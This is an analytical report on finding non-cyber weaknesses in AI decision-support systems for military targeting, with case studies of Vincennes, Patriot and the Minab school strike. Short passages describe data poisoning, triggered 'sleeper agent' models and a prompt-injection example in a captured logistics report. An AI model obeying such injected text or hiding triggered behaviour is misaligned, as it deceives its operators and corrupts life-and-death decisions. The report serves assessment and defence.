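# Finding and Assessing Non-Cyber Vulnerabilities in AI-Enabled Military Command Systems

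## What AI does in military command, and what counts as a non-cyber vulnerability

Command and control is the people, procedures and equipment through which a commander directs military forces. That equipment now includes artificial intelligence that fuses intelligence, nominates targets and drafts plans, which a person then approves or rejects. Such a system can lead to a disastrous decision even if nobody has broken into it. Its records may be years out of date, its model may be used in terrain unlike any in its training data, and the officer who approves its output may trust it too much or have too little time to check it. An assessor has to understand what the software does, then find weaknesses of this kind before they cause deaths and judge how serious they are.

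### From sensor to approved decision

A decision support system is software that analyses information and offers findings or recommendations which a human may accept or reject. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, a survey of military uses of the technology, date such systems back to the 1970s, when they relied on intricate decision trees. Developers now train models on large volumes of data instead. Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024), in *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, sort the systems' tasks into situational awareness, planning and execution, and prediction, and they are most wary of prediction. Forecasters can predict the weather only a week or so ahead, even though it follows fairly well-understood physical laws, and few models of combat that go beyond physics have ever been adequately validated.

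Much of the debate concerns the use of AI in the targeting cycle, which runs from finding a possible target through checking, approval and strike to assessing the result. Rosen and Anderson-Samways's *AI Decision Support Systems* follows a single piece of information through the cycle in an imagined case. A satellite photographs a site where vehicles are hidden. The system detects the vehicles and combines the image with posts by nearby civilians about unusual military movement and with intercepted messages between enemy commanders. It then produces a ranked list of targets, each with a confidence level, the sources, and an estimate of the harm a strike would do to civilians and their surroundings.

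An analyst picks the site from the list and asks for ways to strike it. The system proposes courses of action, or possible plans, that each pair an available aircraft or launcher with a munition. New intelligence then indicates that the vehicles are about to leave, so the analyst asks for options that use only forces already in the area. The revised plan uses a weapon with a larger blast, and the estimate of civilian harm rises. The targeting officer, the commander and a military lawyer weigh the chance that the target escapes against the added danger to civilians, and the commander decides.

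Humans made choices at several points in this story, but the commander received only a rank, a confidence level and a casualty estimate, and the software generated every option. Rosen and Anderson-Samways conclude that such systems structure the decision before the human enters it. The commander can still refuse, but has little time before the vehicles leave to go back to the picture and check whether those shapes are vehicles at all.

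### The Maven Smart System

The best-known system of this kind is the US military's Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir. It grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon effort that began in 2017 to sort drone footage with computer vision. According to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026), it now combines radar signals, satellite and drone imagery and electronic communications into one picture of the battlefield. It also identifies the friendly unit best placed to strike a given target and generates courses of action, including the direction of attack and the munition. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said commanders used to consult eight or nine systems and can now go from identifying a target to acting on it within a single system.

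Use of the Maven Smart System has spread beyond a small group of specialists. In May 2024, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (Albon, 2024) reported that a new contract would bring the system to thousands of people at five combatant commands, the top-level US headquarters for a region or function. By January 2026 about 50,000 people used it. By September, after the start of the American campaign against Iran, the number had passed 100,000, according to a Pentagon official at a conference covered in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). On 1 October the Marine Corps opened accounts to authorised personnel at every level of the commands concerned, according to *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026). The system's uses have also widened, and *Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026) lists logistics,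 readiness and budgeting among them. A trial with a dozen trained targeting analysts would therefore provide little evidence of how most of these people use the system.

The pace matters as much as the numbers. Stanley credited Maven with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or roughly 340 a day. *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI* (Stan, 2026) summarises an interview in which Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, went further. He said that planning 1,000 strikes for a single day once took 50 people two weeks, and that one person can now do it with AI in four hours. That is a little over fourteen seconds per strike. Sankar sells the product and may be describing its best performance, and other people presumably review the plan afterwards. He also objected to the idea that AI picks the targets, and described targeting as a process.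 That may well be true, but it leaves open how much attention the humans in the process can give to any one strike.

Maven began using language models, AI models that read and write text, in late 2024 with Claude, made by the American company Anthropic. Klare reports that commanders could use the combined system to draw up target lists by type (radar stations, missile batteries, senior commanders), rank the targets by strategic importance, and get new lists within minutes once damage reports came in. Scientific American described Claude's role more modestly, saying that it summarised information for the department and could not fire weapons. The two accounts are compatible, because even a summary determines which facts a busy officer reads.

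The Pentagon has since stopped using Anthropic's products, including Claude, after a dispute over the company's safeguards. Sankar said in October 2026 that the department now uses models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, as well as open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron. Application developers choose the model themselves. An assessor therefore can no longer tell from the name "Maven" which language model is in use, and two headquarters could receive different summaries of the same reports.

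An agent is a language model that carries out a chain of steps by itself, such as searching, querying a database or running another program, and then decides what to do next. In Rosen and Anderson-Samways's imagined case, agents fuse the intelligence before any analyst sees a list. Ask Sage, a platform for US government employees, already offers agents for administrative tasks. Each step an agent takes over is one where a person might have noticed something odd. Companies have also demonstrated all-purpose assistants that identify enemy units, analyse intelligence, propose plans and send commands to vehicles through ordinary conversation. Probasco and colleagues worry about this breadth, arguing that operators who talk to a tool as they would to a colleague are likely to use it for tasks for which nobody has tested it.

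Other countries have comparable systems. Israel's Lavender uses phone records, social media connections and changes of address to score individuals as possible threats. Its Gospel system does similar work for buildings and infrastructure. Public knowledge of Lavender comes mainly from journalists' interviews with Israeli intelligence analysts. China's armed forces have asked industry for software to support decisions at battalion and company level, and the Chinese firm StarSee markets a "Real-time Combat Intelligence Guidance System". BFM.ru's *Украина стала одним из полигонов для обкатки системы Maven* (August 2026) describes Ukraine as one of Maven's proving grounds, though BFM.ru is a Russian outlet writing about an enemy.

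### Weaknesses that need no intruder

A non-cyber vulnerability is a weakness that can produce a wrong decision without anyone gaining unauthorised access to the system. Suppose a headquarters strikes a building that has housed a clinic for years because its database labels the building a barracks. If an intruder changed the label from "clinic" to "barracks", that is a cyber attack, and a security team can look for the stolen password and the altered entry. If the building was once a barracks and nobody corrected the label when the soldiers left, the strike kills the same people, but the logs would show no intrusion and the system would pass a security inspection.

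Such weaknesses fall into five groups. The simplest are in the data, meaning the records and sensor feeds the system draws on during use. The clinic is a hypothetical example, and the strike on a school in Minab, Iran, is a real one. According to a preliminary US assessment, the intelligence maps still did not show that part of a former military base had become a school.

A model can fail even when every record is correct. The usual cause is distribution shift, a difference between the conditions a model was trained on and the conditions it is used in. Probasco and colleagues give the example of software that finds flooded buildings in overhead images. A model trained to do this in Houston might not work in Germany or Russia, where the landscape looks different.

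People can also rely on a system too much or too little. The aim is calibrated reliance, which means relying on the system as far as its accuracy in the case at hand warrants. Automation bias is following a machine's advice when it is wrong, or missing a problem because the machine gave no alert. Algorithm aversion is rejecting the advice when it is right. Automation bias can feel reasonable, as when an analyst who has checked forty alerts and found them all correct accepts the forty-first without reading it.

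The fourth group of vulnerabilities concerns workflow and organisation. The software and each person may do their part well but still fail together, as when recommendations arrive faster than reviewers can read them. Dependence on a single supplier also belongs in this group. Claude was for a time the only AI model authorised for classified settings, and Fortune (2026) quotes a Pentagon official on the "whoa moment" when its leaders realised they had no alternative. Sankar says the replacement had no operational impact, which may be true if the measure is whether the work continued. Scientific American points to a slower effect, which is that every model fails in its own characteristic ways, so operators who have spent months with one have to unlearn what they expect of it.

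In the last group, an enemy deceives the system by changing what its sensors observe. For example, the enemy might park inflatable tanks in a field and hide the real ones under nets. The camera works, the link is secure and the picture is authentic, but the resulting conclusion about where the tanks are is false.

Real failures tend to involve more than one of these groups. An outdated record can put a building high on a list, a high confidence score can discourage questions, and a short queue time can leave no chance to ask them. The groups are useful mainly because each needs a different kind of test. An audit of map dates, for example, will find the clinic but won't detect that the analyst has stopped reading alerts.

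### Where the boundary with cybersecurity runs

Some attacks are close to the line between cyber and non-cyber, such as poisoning training data, in which an adversary plants material that teaches a model something false. Developers of language models collect much of their text from the public internet, where anyone can publish. Wood and colleagues cite research in which as few as 250 poisoned items were enough to compromise a model. The weakness counts as non-cyber if the adversary posted the items on open websites and the developer collected them, because nobody broke in. Entering the developer's servers and altering the collection there would be a cyber attack, even though the result would be the same.

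Hidden behaviour planted in a model can also be a cyber or a non-cyber vulnerability, depending on how it was planted. Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe "sleeper agents", models that behave normally in tests and turn against their operators' intent when a particular trigger appears. Attackers can plant such behaviour by poisoning public data, without a break-in, whereas tampering with the finished model requires access to it. The two look identical to the operator. *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a chapter of a US National Academies study for the Air Force, points out that testing cannot rule out hidden behaviour, because no one can try every possible trigger. It recommends making such attacks hard to carry out and monitoring the model's performance while it runs.

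Misleading text in a document is the hardest case to classify. An enemy might leave a logistics report to be captured, containing a line that tells any language model to omit a certain depot from its summary. A language model receives its instructions and the documents it reads as one stream of text, so it can mistake text in a document for an instruction. Security specialists call this prompt injection and usually treat it as their responsibility. Under the definition used here, it is non-cyber if the document arrived through the intended channel and only distorted the summary. If the text causes an AI agent to open files or send out data that the text's author has no right to access, that is unauthorised access, and the case goes to the security team.

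The distinction between cyber and non-cyber vulnerabilities thus depends on how the error enters the system. Separating accidents from attacks instead would be less useful, because fog and a camouflage net can defeat the same camera for much the same reason, and one set of trials can expose both. How the error enters also shows which defences can work. Passwords and encryption stop intruders, but they do not prevent a system from mistaking an inflatable tank for a real one. However, assessors often cannot tell how a fault got in. If a model misbehaves in response to a trigger, it is sensible to test for the misbehaviour whatever its origin and leave any investigation of tampering to people who can examine the supply chain.

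### The case for putting cybersecurity first

The National Academies, by contrast, write that the most likely risks to AI-enabled systems "are enabled through cyber access", whether to the data, the model, the surrounding software or the output. They reason that an AI component is software on a network and has all the weaknesses of such software, so an intruder who gets in does not need sophisticated attacks on the model. Many attacks in the research literature assume unimpeded access to the model, which ordinary protections prevent. They judge that the Pentagon's "zero trust" approach, which requires every user, device and data flow to continually prove its identity, would cover "much, if not all" of the ways an adversary could attack the AI.

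This argument has considerable merit. Someone inside the system can cause almost any of the failures described above at will, and an armed force that neglected its networks to study its analysts' habits would make a serious mistake. But the chapter supports its ranking with argument and gives no count of incidents. Part of the argument also seems to go too far. The National Academies hold that authenticating sensors largely deals with attacks on a system in the field, but authentication can't establish that the object in a picture was a tank, only that the picture came from the right camera.

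The chapter itself covers much of what the ranking leaves out. It acknowledges that camouflage, concealment and deception work against a system with strong cyber defences, and it calls for research on that scenario. It adds that attacks developed on an accessible model may also work on a protected one, which makes denying access less reassuring. It also describes faults that can occur without an enemy: a model with no training data from freezing weather, a lens that slowly gathers dirt, and a sensor software update that subtly changes the images. It says little about the people who use the output, beyond finding that the effect of adversarial attacks on humans and AI working together "has not been well understood". The study also dates from 2023, before a language model became part of Maven. Cyber access may still be the most likely route for a deliberate attack, but the weaknesses that remain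 once the network is secure are not necessarily few or minor.

### Naming the system under criticism

Wood and colleagues argue that AI is a class of technologies and that a fault in one may be absent from another, so a criticism has to name the type of system it concerns. The same applies to any other assessment of "military AI". Their examples are persuasive. Facial recognition, which the firm Clearview AI has offered to Ukraine, raises questions of bias and false matches. A program by the firm Primer that transcribes and summarises intercepted radio traffic may instead mistake a harmless local expression for a suspicious one. GAMECHANGER, a search tool for Pentagon policy documents, mostly retrieves texts rather than writing them, so it avoids many of the problems of language models that compose reports.

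Wood and colleagues also observe that the severity of a mistake depends on what people do with the system's output. A system that nominates targets can make the same mistake at the same rate as one that only processes intelligence, but the consequences are worse because of how people use the result. The type of model therefore determines only part of the risk. They acknowledge that context usually matters more than the system itself in deciding whether a use is acceptable, but they set context aside for reasons of length.

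Maven contains object detectors, language models, ranking software and a common display. An assessor has to examine how these interact with one another and with their users, because several of the weaknesses described above arise only in those interactions. The assessor also needs claims specific enough to test. One such claim would be that when the language model condenses ten intelligence reports into one paragraph for a night-shift targeting officer, it drops the date of the oldest report, and the officer has no quick way to find that date. "Maven is unreliable" is too vague to test, and "its language model makes things up" is nearly as vague.

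## Learning from past failures

Past accidents are a good source of claims specific enough to test, because each one shows how a particular weakness led to a particular wrong decision. An assessor first establishes the sequence of events, using recordings and dated documents where they exist, since witnesses often remember the order differently. At each point the assessor asks what the machine showed, what the people believed, and which check should have caught the error. What people believe can easily differ from what the machine shows, as when a screen shows the right altitude while everyone in the room believes a wrong one.

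The next step is to separate causes from circumstances. One practical test is to imagine changing only one factor and ask whether the wrong decision would probably still have followed. If a strike hits a clinic that a database lists as a barracks, the label was a cause, because nobody would have struck the clinic had it been labelled correctly. If the strike happened at night but the day shift would have approved it from the same record, the hour was only a circumstance. A failure can have several causes, because several checks usually have to fail before anyone dies. The answers are judgements about events that never took place, and some will be much more certain than others.

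Hindsight makes past failures harder to assess, because someone reading about a disaster knows which of fifty messages mattered, and the officer on duty did not. The assessor therefore has to reconstruct what else was competing for that officer's attention. If it seems that the officer should have noticed a message, the assessor should ask why they didn't.

### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 near the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that connects radar, displays and missiles. Later accounts often present the case as an early example of a machine misleading its users. In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, the law professor Crootof (2026) writes that Aegis mislabelled the airliner with the icon of an Iranian fighter, and names automation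 bias as a primary cause. The Navy's 1988 investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, had the tapes of the data Aegis recorded, and it supports a different reading.

The airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, a joint civilian and military airfield, while Vincennes was in a gun battle with Iranian boats. The ship fired about seven minutes later. Its captain had known of the aircraft as a possible threat for less than four minutes. According to the tapes, the aircraft climbed steadily and transmitted a civilian identification code. But crew members in the ship's combat information centre told the captain that it was an F-14 fighter and, towards the end, that it was descending and gathering speed.

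The F-14 identification came from a person, not from Aegis, which could track an aircraft but was not designed to work out its type. An operator had aimed the equipment that reads identification codes at the airfield and left it there as the airliner flew away. The equipment briefly picked up a military code, probably from an aircraft on the ground, and the operator attached that code to the airliner. Once someone had said "F-14", others accepted the label with no independent reason to believe it.

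Fogarty's team found no machine reading that showed the reported descent. They attributed the report to "scenario fulfilment", in which crew members under stress unconsciously fitted new information to the attack they already expected. The display made this mistake easier. Altitude appeared only as a number on small console screens, with no sign of whether it was rising or falling, and the large screens in front of the captain did not show it. To see that the aircraft was climbing, someone had to remember one number and compare it with the next during a battle.

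One officer said the aircraft might be commercial, and the captain acknowledged the remark, but nobody followed it up. The captain of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, tracked the same aircraft and judged it no threat. The gun battle and the airliner's failure to answer radio calls made the mistake more likely, but the misattributed code and the false reports of a descent contributed more. A correct report that the aircraft was climbing would have given the captain a strong reason to wait before firing.

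Confirmation bias describes what happened aboard Vincennes better than automation bias, which explains little of it. The crew did trust one stray reading too much, but they then disregarded a continuous record that contradicted it. Crootof uses the term confirmation bias for two mistaken American strikes in Afghanistan, in 2015 and 2021, in which operators read ambiguous information as evidence of a legitimate target. An assessor who tested only the accuracy of the Aegis radar would have rated the system highly and missed the weakness, which lay in how information passed from the console to the captain.

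### Patriot, 2003

Fifteen years later, during the invasion of Iraq, American crews made nearly the opposite mistake with Patriot, a ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. On 23 March 2003 a Patriot battery destroyed a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. On 2 April Patriot missiles hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. Between the two shootdowns, the pilot of an American F-16 attacked a Patriot radar that had locked on to the jet, but nobody died. The system's software had classed the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile.

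According to the British board of inquiry, the Tornado was descending towards its base on a path that met the software's broad criteria for an anti-radiation missile. The battery sent an electronic challenge that a friendly aircraft should answer, but received no valid reply, probably because the Tornado's equipment had failed. The battery was still waiting for part of its communications equipment, so its crew could not easily check their information against other units'. They had about a minute to decide and believed a missile was heading for them.

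A better classification rule, a working identification reply from the Tornado or a quick check of another unit's radar picture would each probably have prevented the shootdown. The shortage of time is harder to treat as a separate cause. It left no room for a second opinion, but it arose because the software falsely reported a missile.

In a 2005 summary of its review, the Defense Science Board, a panel of outside experts that advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot operated largely automatically and that the Army trained its operators to trust the software. That approach made some sense for the war the designers expected, with heavy missile attacks and few friendly aircraft nearby. In Iraq, however, the coalition flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriot crews engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles.

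Those numbers matter because of the base rate, the share of examined objects that are what the system is meant to detect. If every sortie had passed in front of a Patriot radar, fewer than one object in 4,500 would have been an enemy missile. A classifier that mistook one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile would then have raised about four false alarms alongside nine real threats. Many sorties never came near a battery, so this is only an illustration, but it shows how a large share of a system's alarms can be false even when its error rate is tiny.

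John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, studied Patriot crews after the shootdowns. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he wrote that testers had seen the software misclassify aircraft years before the war and that the Army had not solved the problem. Training consisted largely of drills and did little to teach operators when to doubt a classification. Hawley argued that automation had changed the operator's job from controlling the system to supervising it, which requires more expertise, but that the Army had treated automation as a reason to require less.

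The operators' trust therefore came partly from what the Army had taught them, and an assessor who examined only their conduct on the day would miss this. The comparison with Vincennes also shows the danger of drawing a general rule from one accident. Believing the instruments would have helped the captain in 1988, but in 2003 it would still have led to the deaths of the three airmen.

ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) points out that Aegis and Patriot follow fixed rules, so engineers can trace why a given input produced a given output. After the Tornado shootdown, investigators could identify which criteria were too broad. Today's trained models contain no list of criteria to check, so an investigator may be able to reproduce an error without finding a reason for it. The older cases are therefore a better guide to how people behave around machines than to how current models fail.

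### Minab, 28 February 2026

On the first day of the American and Israeli campaign against Iran, missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in the country's south. The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that a preliminary military investigation had found the United States responsible. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, O'Connor (2026) writes that the Pentagon had still not released its findings by 26 November. Public information about the strike comes from satellite images, survivors, and officials who spoke anonymously to journalists. Some of those officials may want the blame to fall elsewhere.

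The number of dead is uncertain, though counts that identify victims by name deserve the most weight. In April the prosecutor of Minab County announced a final toll of 156, including 120 students, replacing an earlier figure of 168. Airwars (2026), a London group that documents civilian deaths, identified 157 people by name, 123 of them children, and according to AP it puts the upper limit at 168. A UN fact-finding mission also counted 157. Crootof gives at least 175, and KSL's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence* cites Iranian state media for 168 children and 14 teachers, or 182 in all. State media had earlier given 168 as the total for everyone killed, so the figure of 182 may come from a misreading.

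The time of the attack is also in dispute. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* (2026) puts it between about 10:00 and 10:45 a.m., while the testimony Airwars collected points to roughly 11:16 to 11:30. Accounts differ on whether two or three missiles hit the school. These details affect where an assessor should look for the failure. Just Security asks whether anyone reassessed the target between impacts, but a teacher who survived said that less than a minute separated the first two. If that is right, nobody had time to examine new images, and the errors that mattered came before the launch.

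#### How the school stayed on the target list

The school building once belonged to a base of the naval arm of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Between 2013 and 2016 it was fenced off, watchtowers were removed and three public entrances were opened. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), carrying a Washington Post analysis of satellite images, reports that a play area was visible on Google Earth by 2017. Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings, and it had a website or other online presence for years.

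An American analyst noticed the change in 2019 and recorded it in a digital intelligence tool that had no link to the official target database, according to a Los Angeles Times investigation summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. Analysts reviewed the building several more times, but nobody corrected the database. A US official similarly told AP that one analyst had identified the school as early as seven years before, but that the finding did not spread sufficiently between agencies.

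The central database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. The Pentagon plans to replace it with a more automated system, MARS, but that project is years late, and Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to MIDB. The Los Angeles Times reported that some target data for Syria in the mid-2010s were ten or twenty years old. The database therefore probably contained other bad records besides the one for Minab.

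The error then passed into the strike plan. Officers at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, created coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency, according to The New York Times. Just Security places the failure in target development, the phase in which staff confirm that a proposed target is lawful, and notes that under American doctrine they should examine current intelligence rather than simply accept an inherited label. A military lawyer also reviews each target, but a lawyer working from the same label will reach the same wrong answer. This is a common-cause failure, in which several checks fail at once because they depend on the same faulty information.

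#### The checks that might have caught it

CNN reported in July that the database had contained warnings. According to Consortium News' *US Commanders ‘Bypassed Warnings’ on School Massacre* (2026), three sources said senior officers received messages that the intelligence was years old and "needed to be re-vetted". The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that the alerts were part of the platform staff use to develop targets. Two of the sources said commanders bypassed the alerts for "expediency", because they did not want to delay the target lists at the start of the war. If this is accurate, the system flagged the outdated intelligence and commanders chose to proceed despite the warnings.

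Target vetting, an optional check on the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target, was another possible safeguard. It is unclear whether Central Command carried it out, though a former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it for the first day of a new campaign would be unthinkable. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), former officers describe a further review in the last 24 to 48 hours before an attack, when people look over the targets again and can send anything odd to image-comparison software. The comparison depends on a reviewer noticing something odd, and a reviewer who has only an old picture of a military compound has little reason to ask for one.

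Specialists in civilian harm might have asked anyway. Human Rights Watch's *Iran US School Attack Findings Show Need for Reform Accountability* (2026) lists teams that advise on the civilian environment among the improvements American forces had made in recent years. The Pentagon cut back these teams under Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. Its Civilian Protection Center of Excellence went from 40 people in January 2025 to nine by the end of that year, according to an unreleased Pentagon report that The Intercept's *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026) describes. The Intercept also reports, citing Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, that the command's own team went from ten people to one. According to TribLive, Cooper's spokesman denied that only one person had the assignment but gave no other number.

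The cuts removed a chance to catch the error, but nobody outside the investigation can say how good that chance was. A former Pentagon official told AP that the bombing followed naturally from the cuts, but the timing makes this less certain. The 2019 note went astray long before Hegseth took office, and the repeated reviews that failed to correct the record may also have taken place before then. Wes Bryant, who led the center's assessments of civilian harm until the Pentagon pushed him out, told AP that the no-strike list, which records protected sites such as schools and hospitals, was already known to be out of date when he worked there. The cuts then stopped updates to the list. A full team might have found the school in time, but it would have had to reach this one entry among a great many.

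The pace of the campaign reduced the other chances. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The Pentagon hasn't published how many reviewers there were or how much they had prepared in advance, so we can't calculate how long they spent on each target. But the warnings were reportedly bypassed because time was short, which ties the pace to a specific decision.

#### The dispute over AI's part

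In the first weeks many people suspected AI, partly because the Pentagon and Anthropic had just argued publicly over the use of Claude. Albergotti's sources, former officers and people familiar with the campaign, blamed humans. They said the compound was a deliberate target, meaning planners chose it in advance, and had probably been on a human-compiled list for years. The military mostly used AI to find unknown or moving targets. Albergotti added that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, since software can compare old and new images and search the internet far faster than an analyst. Just Security reported that officials also told reporters an AI error was unlikely.

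Crootof reached a similar conclusion in April through different reasoning. She accepted that AI might have played a part, but argued that the real problem was a deeply flawed process for choosing targets, and that blaming the technology would distract from it. Just Security was more suspicious of the software, arguing that if Maven took in the old label without verifying it, AI had not created the error but "may have laundered it into the strike package" with an appearance of analytical confidence.

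In September, Bloomberg published an account of the Minab strike based on officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased review. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a partisan newsletter article, retells it. The officials cited outdated intelligence, staff cuts and overreliance on AI. Staff had used Maven to cut work on target lists from hours to minutes. Some Central Command personnel reportedly expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, but it did not do so for Minab. According to *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026), Bloomberg also reported that the site was among those Maven recommended for attack on the first day. Neither article reports that the software ordered or carried out the strike, so Erfan's headline goes further than the reporting.

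Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, it nevertheless added functions to Maven for re-checking intelligence. Palantir has an obvious interest in denying fault, but the first half of its statement is plausible because the Defense Intelligence Agency supplied the data. However, according to the officials, some users believed that Maven checked for stale intelligence, while Palantir says it was never meant to. This mismatch is itself a weakness, and an assessor could have discovered it before the war by asking both Palantir and a few targeting officers whether Maven made this check.

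The March and September accounts conflict less than their headlines suggest. People created the false record and failed to correct it, Maven passed it on as a recommendation, and some staff trusted that recommendation too much. Albergotti is probably right about what software can do to compare images, but this gives no protection if nobody has set the software to do it. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that such casualties often come from unchallenged false assumptions, and that AI that merely copies current military tasks can speed up this type of error.

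CNN's and Bloomberg's accounts of the warnings are harder to reconcile. CNN's sources said commanders ignored warnings, while Bloomberg's said users never received a warning they expected. Both may be true if the alerts were in a separate system from Maven, reached senior officers but not their staff, or concerned the Iranian target data in general rather than this building. Adding an alert might help if none appeared, but it would do little if commanders were willing to override the alerts they already had.

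Correcting the database entry would almost certainly have saved the school, whatever software the headquarters used, so the uncorrected record is the clearest cause. Heeding the warnings would probably have saved it too, since even a brief look at a recent image would have shown a playground. Maven's role is less certain. This type of error can happen without AI, as in 1999, when American forces bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, reportedly because of an outdated map. But without Maven, Central Command might have prepared fewer targets for the first day or spent longer on each. The unpublished review may contain evidence that would settle this, such as records of what Maven displayed and how long anyone looked at it.

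The investigation's history matters to an assessor because a command that cannot examine its errors is likely to repeat them. Cohen reports in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that analysts finished the first two stages of damage assessment within a week. By early July nobody had ordered the third, in which analysts review all the relevant intelligence. Central Command had also restricted access to interviews that could have helped officers who were still choosing targets. A US official replied that the independent investigation was meant to replace the third stage, and that the need to examine failures going back years had caused further delay. That need may justify a slow report, but it is a weaker reason for keeping the interviews from people who were still launching strikes.

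### Did the fault begin in procurement?

Inquiries tend to focus on the last people to touch a system, and Ding (2024) argues in *Machine Failing* that much scholarship does the same. Research on military accidents draws on two rival theories. Normal accidents theory holds that serious failures are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in complicated ways and affect one another quickly. High reliability theory holds that a careful organisation can run even such systems with very few accidents. Ding argues that both focus mainly on what armed forces do with software after they receive it, when contractors and procurement officials have already made many of the decisions that affect safety.

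*Machine Failing* proposes a mechanism by which "waterfall" software development leads to accidents. Developers fix the requirements, build the software and only then test it with its users. Operators can say that a screen is confusing, but by that time changing the basic design is too expensive or too slow. The armed force accepts the software, and its operators work around the defects until a workaround fails and an accident follows. Investigators then record the accident as operator error. Crootof, for example, attributes the 2017 collision of the destroyer USS John S. McCain, which killed ten sailors, to a confusing navigation interface.

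Patriot fits this argument well, since testers knew about the misclassifications long before 2003. Vincennes fits only in part. Early trials with crews under pressure might have shown that they needed to see at a glance whether an aircraft was climbing, but a better display would not have stopped an operator from leaving the code reader aimed at an airfield. Ding's explanation also has to account for the many crews who used the same equipment without shooting down an airliner. Poor design can make an error more likely, but whether one happens also depends heavily on training, leadership and luck.

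At Minab, the argument applies more clearly to the database than to the AI. MARS is a late replacement for a 1980s system, and the delay left analysts with manual data entry and unconnected tools. Palantir, by contrast, added functions to Maven within months of the strike, which a rigid waterfall process would not normally allow. Acquisition problems also cannot explain why commanders bypassed warnings that the software provided.

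Another difficulty with relying on early feedback from operators is that developers will build what those operators request. Lewis told O'Connor that armed forces rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, and so they don't get them. Officers under pressure to produce targets may well ask for the list to be produced faster. Ding's remedy would work best if developers also consulted early with people whose job is to question the list, such as lawyers, civilian-harm specialists and the analysts who maintain the database. An assessor can check the procurement records to see which users the developers consulted, when, and which requests they turned down.

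### What three accidents cannot show

These cases are well known because many people died and investigators or journalists looked into them. They are useful for finding ways a system can fail, but not for estimating how often it does. A failure rate requires a count of all decisions, including the ones that went well, and of all errors, including those that somebody caught or nobody discovered. If a reviewer had opened a recent image of Minab on 27 February and removed the school from the target list, there would be no case to study. Outsiders cannot tell how many times reviewers caught such errors with other targets.

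The same selection effect distorts judgements about the value of AI. The public hears about accidents in which people trusted software too much, but mostly not about the times when software prevented a mistake. Three cases in which human checks failed also cannot show that such checks are generally weak.

Larger collections of incidents let assessors compare causes across many events and decide where to spend time. Crootof cites research on more than 2,000 incidents, which found that misidentification caused half of all civilian harm incidents in Afghanistan. This finding is still based on incidents in which civilians were harmed, so it cannot be used to estimate the chance that any one strike will go wrong.

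For the war in Iran, even the number of incidents that harmed civilians is in doubt. Cooper said in May that he knew of one active civilian casualty investigation from 13,629 munitions, and that the United States could not corroborate reports of strikes on hospitals and schools. Airwars has recorded hundreds of incidents that harmed civilians. A rate of one in 13,629 would look reassuringly low, but it would measure how often the command investigates. The Pentagon had begun to build a database of civilian harm that could have supplied part of the missing count, but according to The Intercept it abandoned the project in 2025.

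## Mapping who decides what, and where it can go wrong

Before choosing tests, an assessor needs to know which decisions a system influences, who makes them and what those people can see. Past accidents suggest where to look, but a headquarters that has never had one may have the same weaknesses. Engineers have developed several methods for finding weaknesses before an accident, mainly in aircraft, missiles and nuclear plants, and these also work for a targeting staff.

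Armed forces keep the workings of real targeting cells secret, so the example here is a hypothetical cell in a wartime headquarters. A decision support system sends the cell 1,000 recommendations a day, each proposing a target. Each recommendation comes with a confidence score, an image, a short summary by a language model, and a label from an intelligence database that another agency maintains. The cell's 20 reviewers handle about 50 recommendations each, mainly to screen out protected sites such as schools and hospitals. A reviewer can pass a recommendation, reject it, or put it on hold while someone checks it. A military lawyer reads what the reviewers pass, and the commander approves the final strike list.

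### Losses and hazards

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) suits this cell because it treats people and software alike. The engineer Nancy Leveson developed it on the premise that accidents often happen even when no part has broken. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes an aircraft whose wheel-speed reading may briefly drop to zero while its brakes pulse to prevent a skid. Every component works as designed, but the braking computer registers the aircraft as stopped and does not brake, although the aircraft is still rolling down the runway.

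The analysis begins with a list of losses, which are outcomes that someone with a stake in the system finds unacceptable. For the cell, one loss is that civilians die in a strike on a protected site, and another is that friendly troops die because nobody struck a real threat in time. The description of a loss should not include a cause such as "human error", because the purpose of the analysis is to find the causes.

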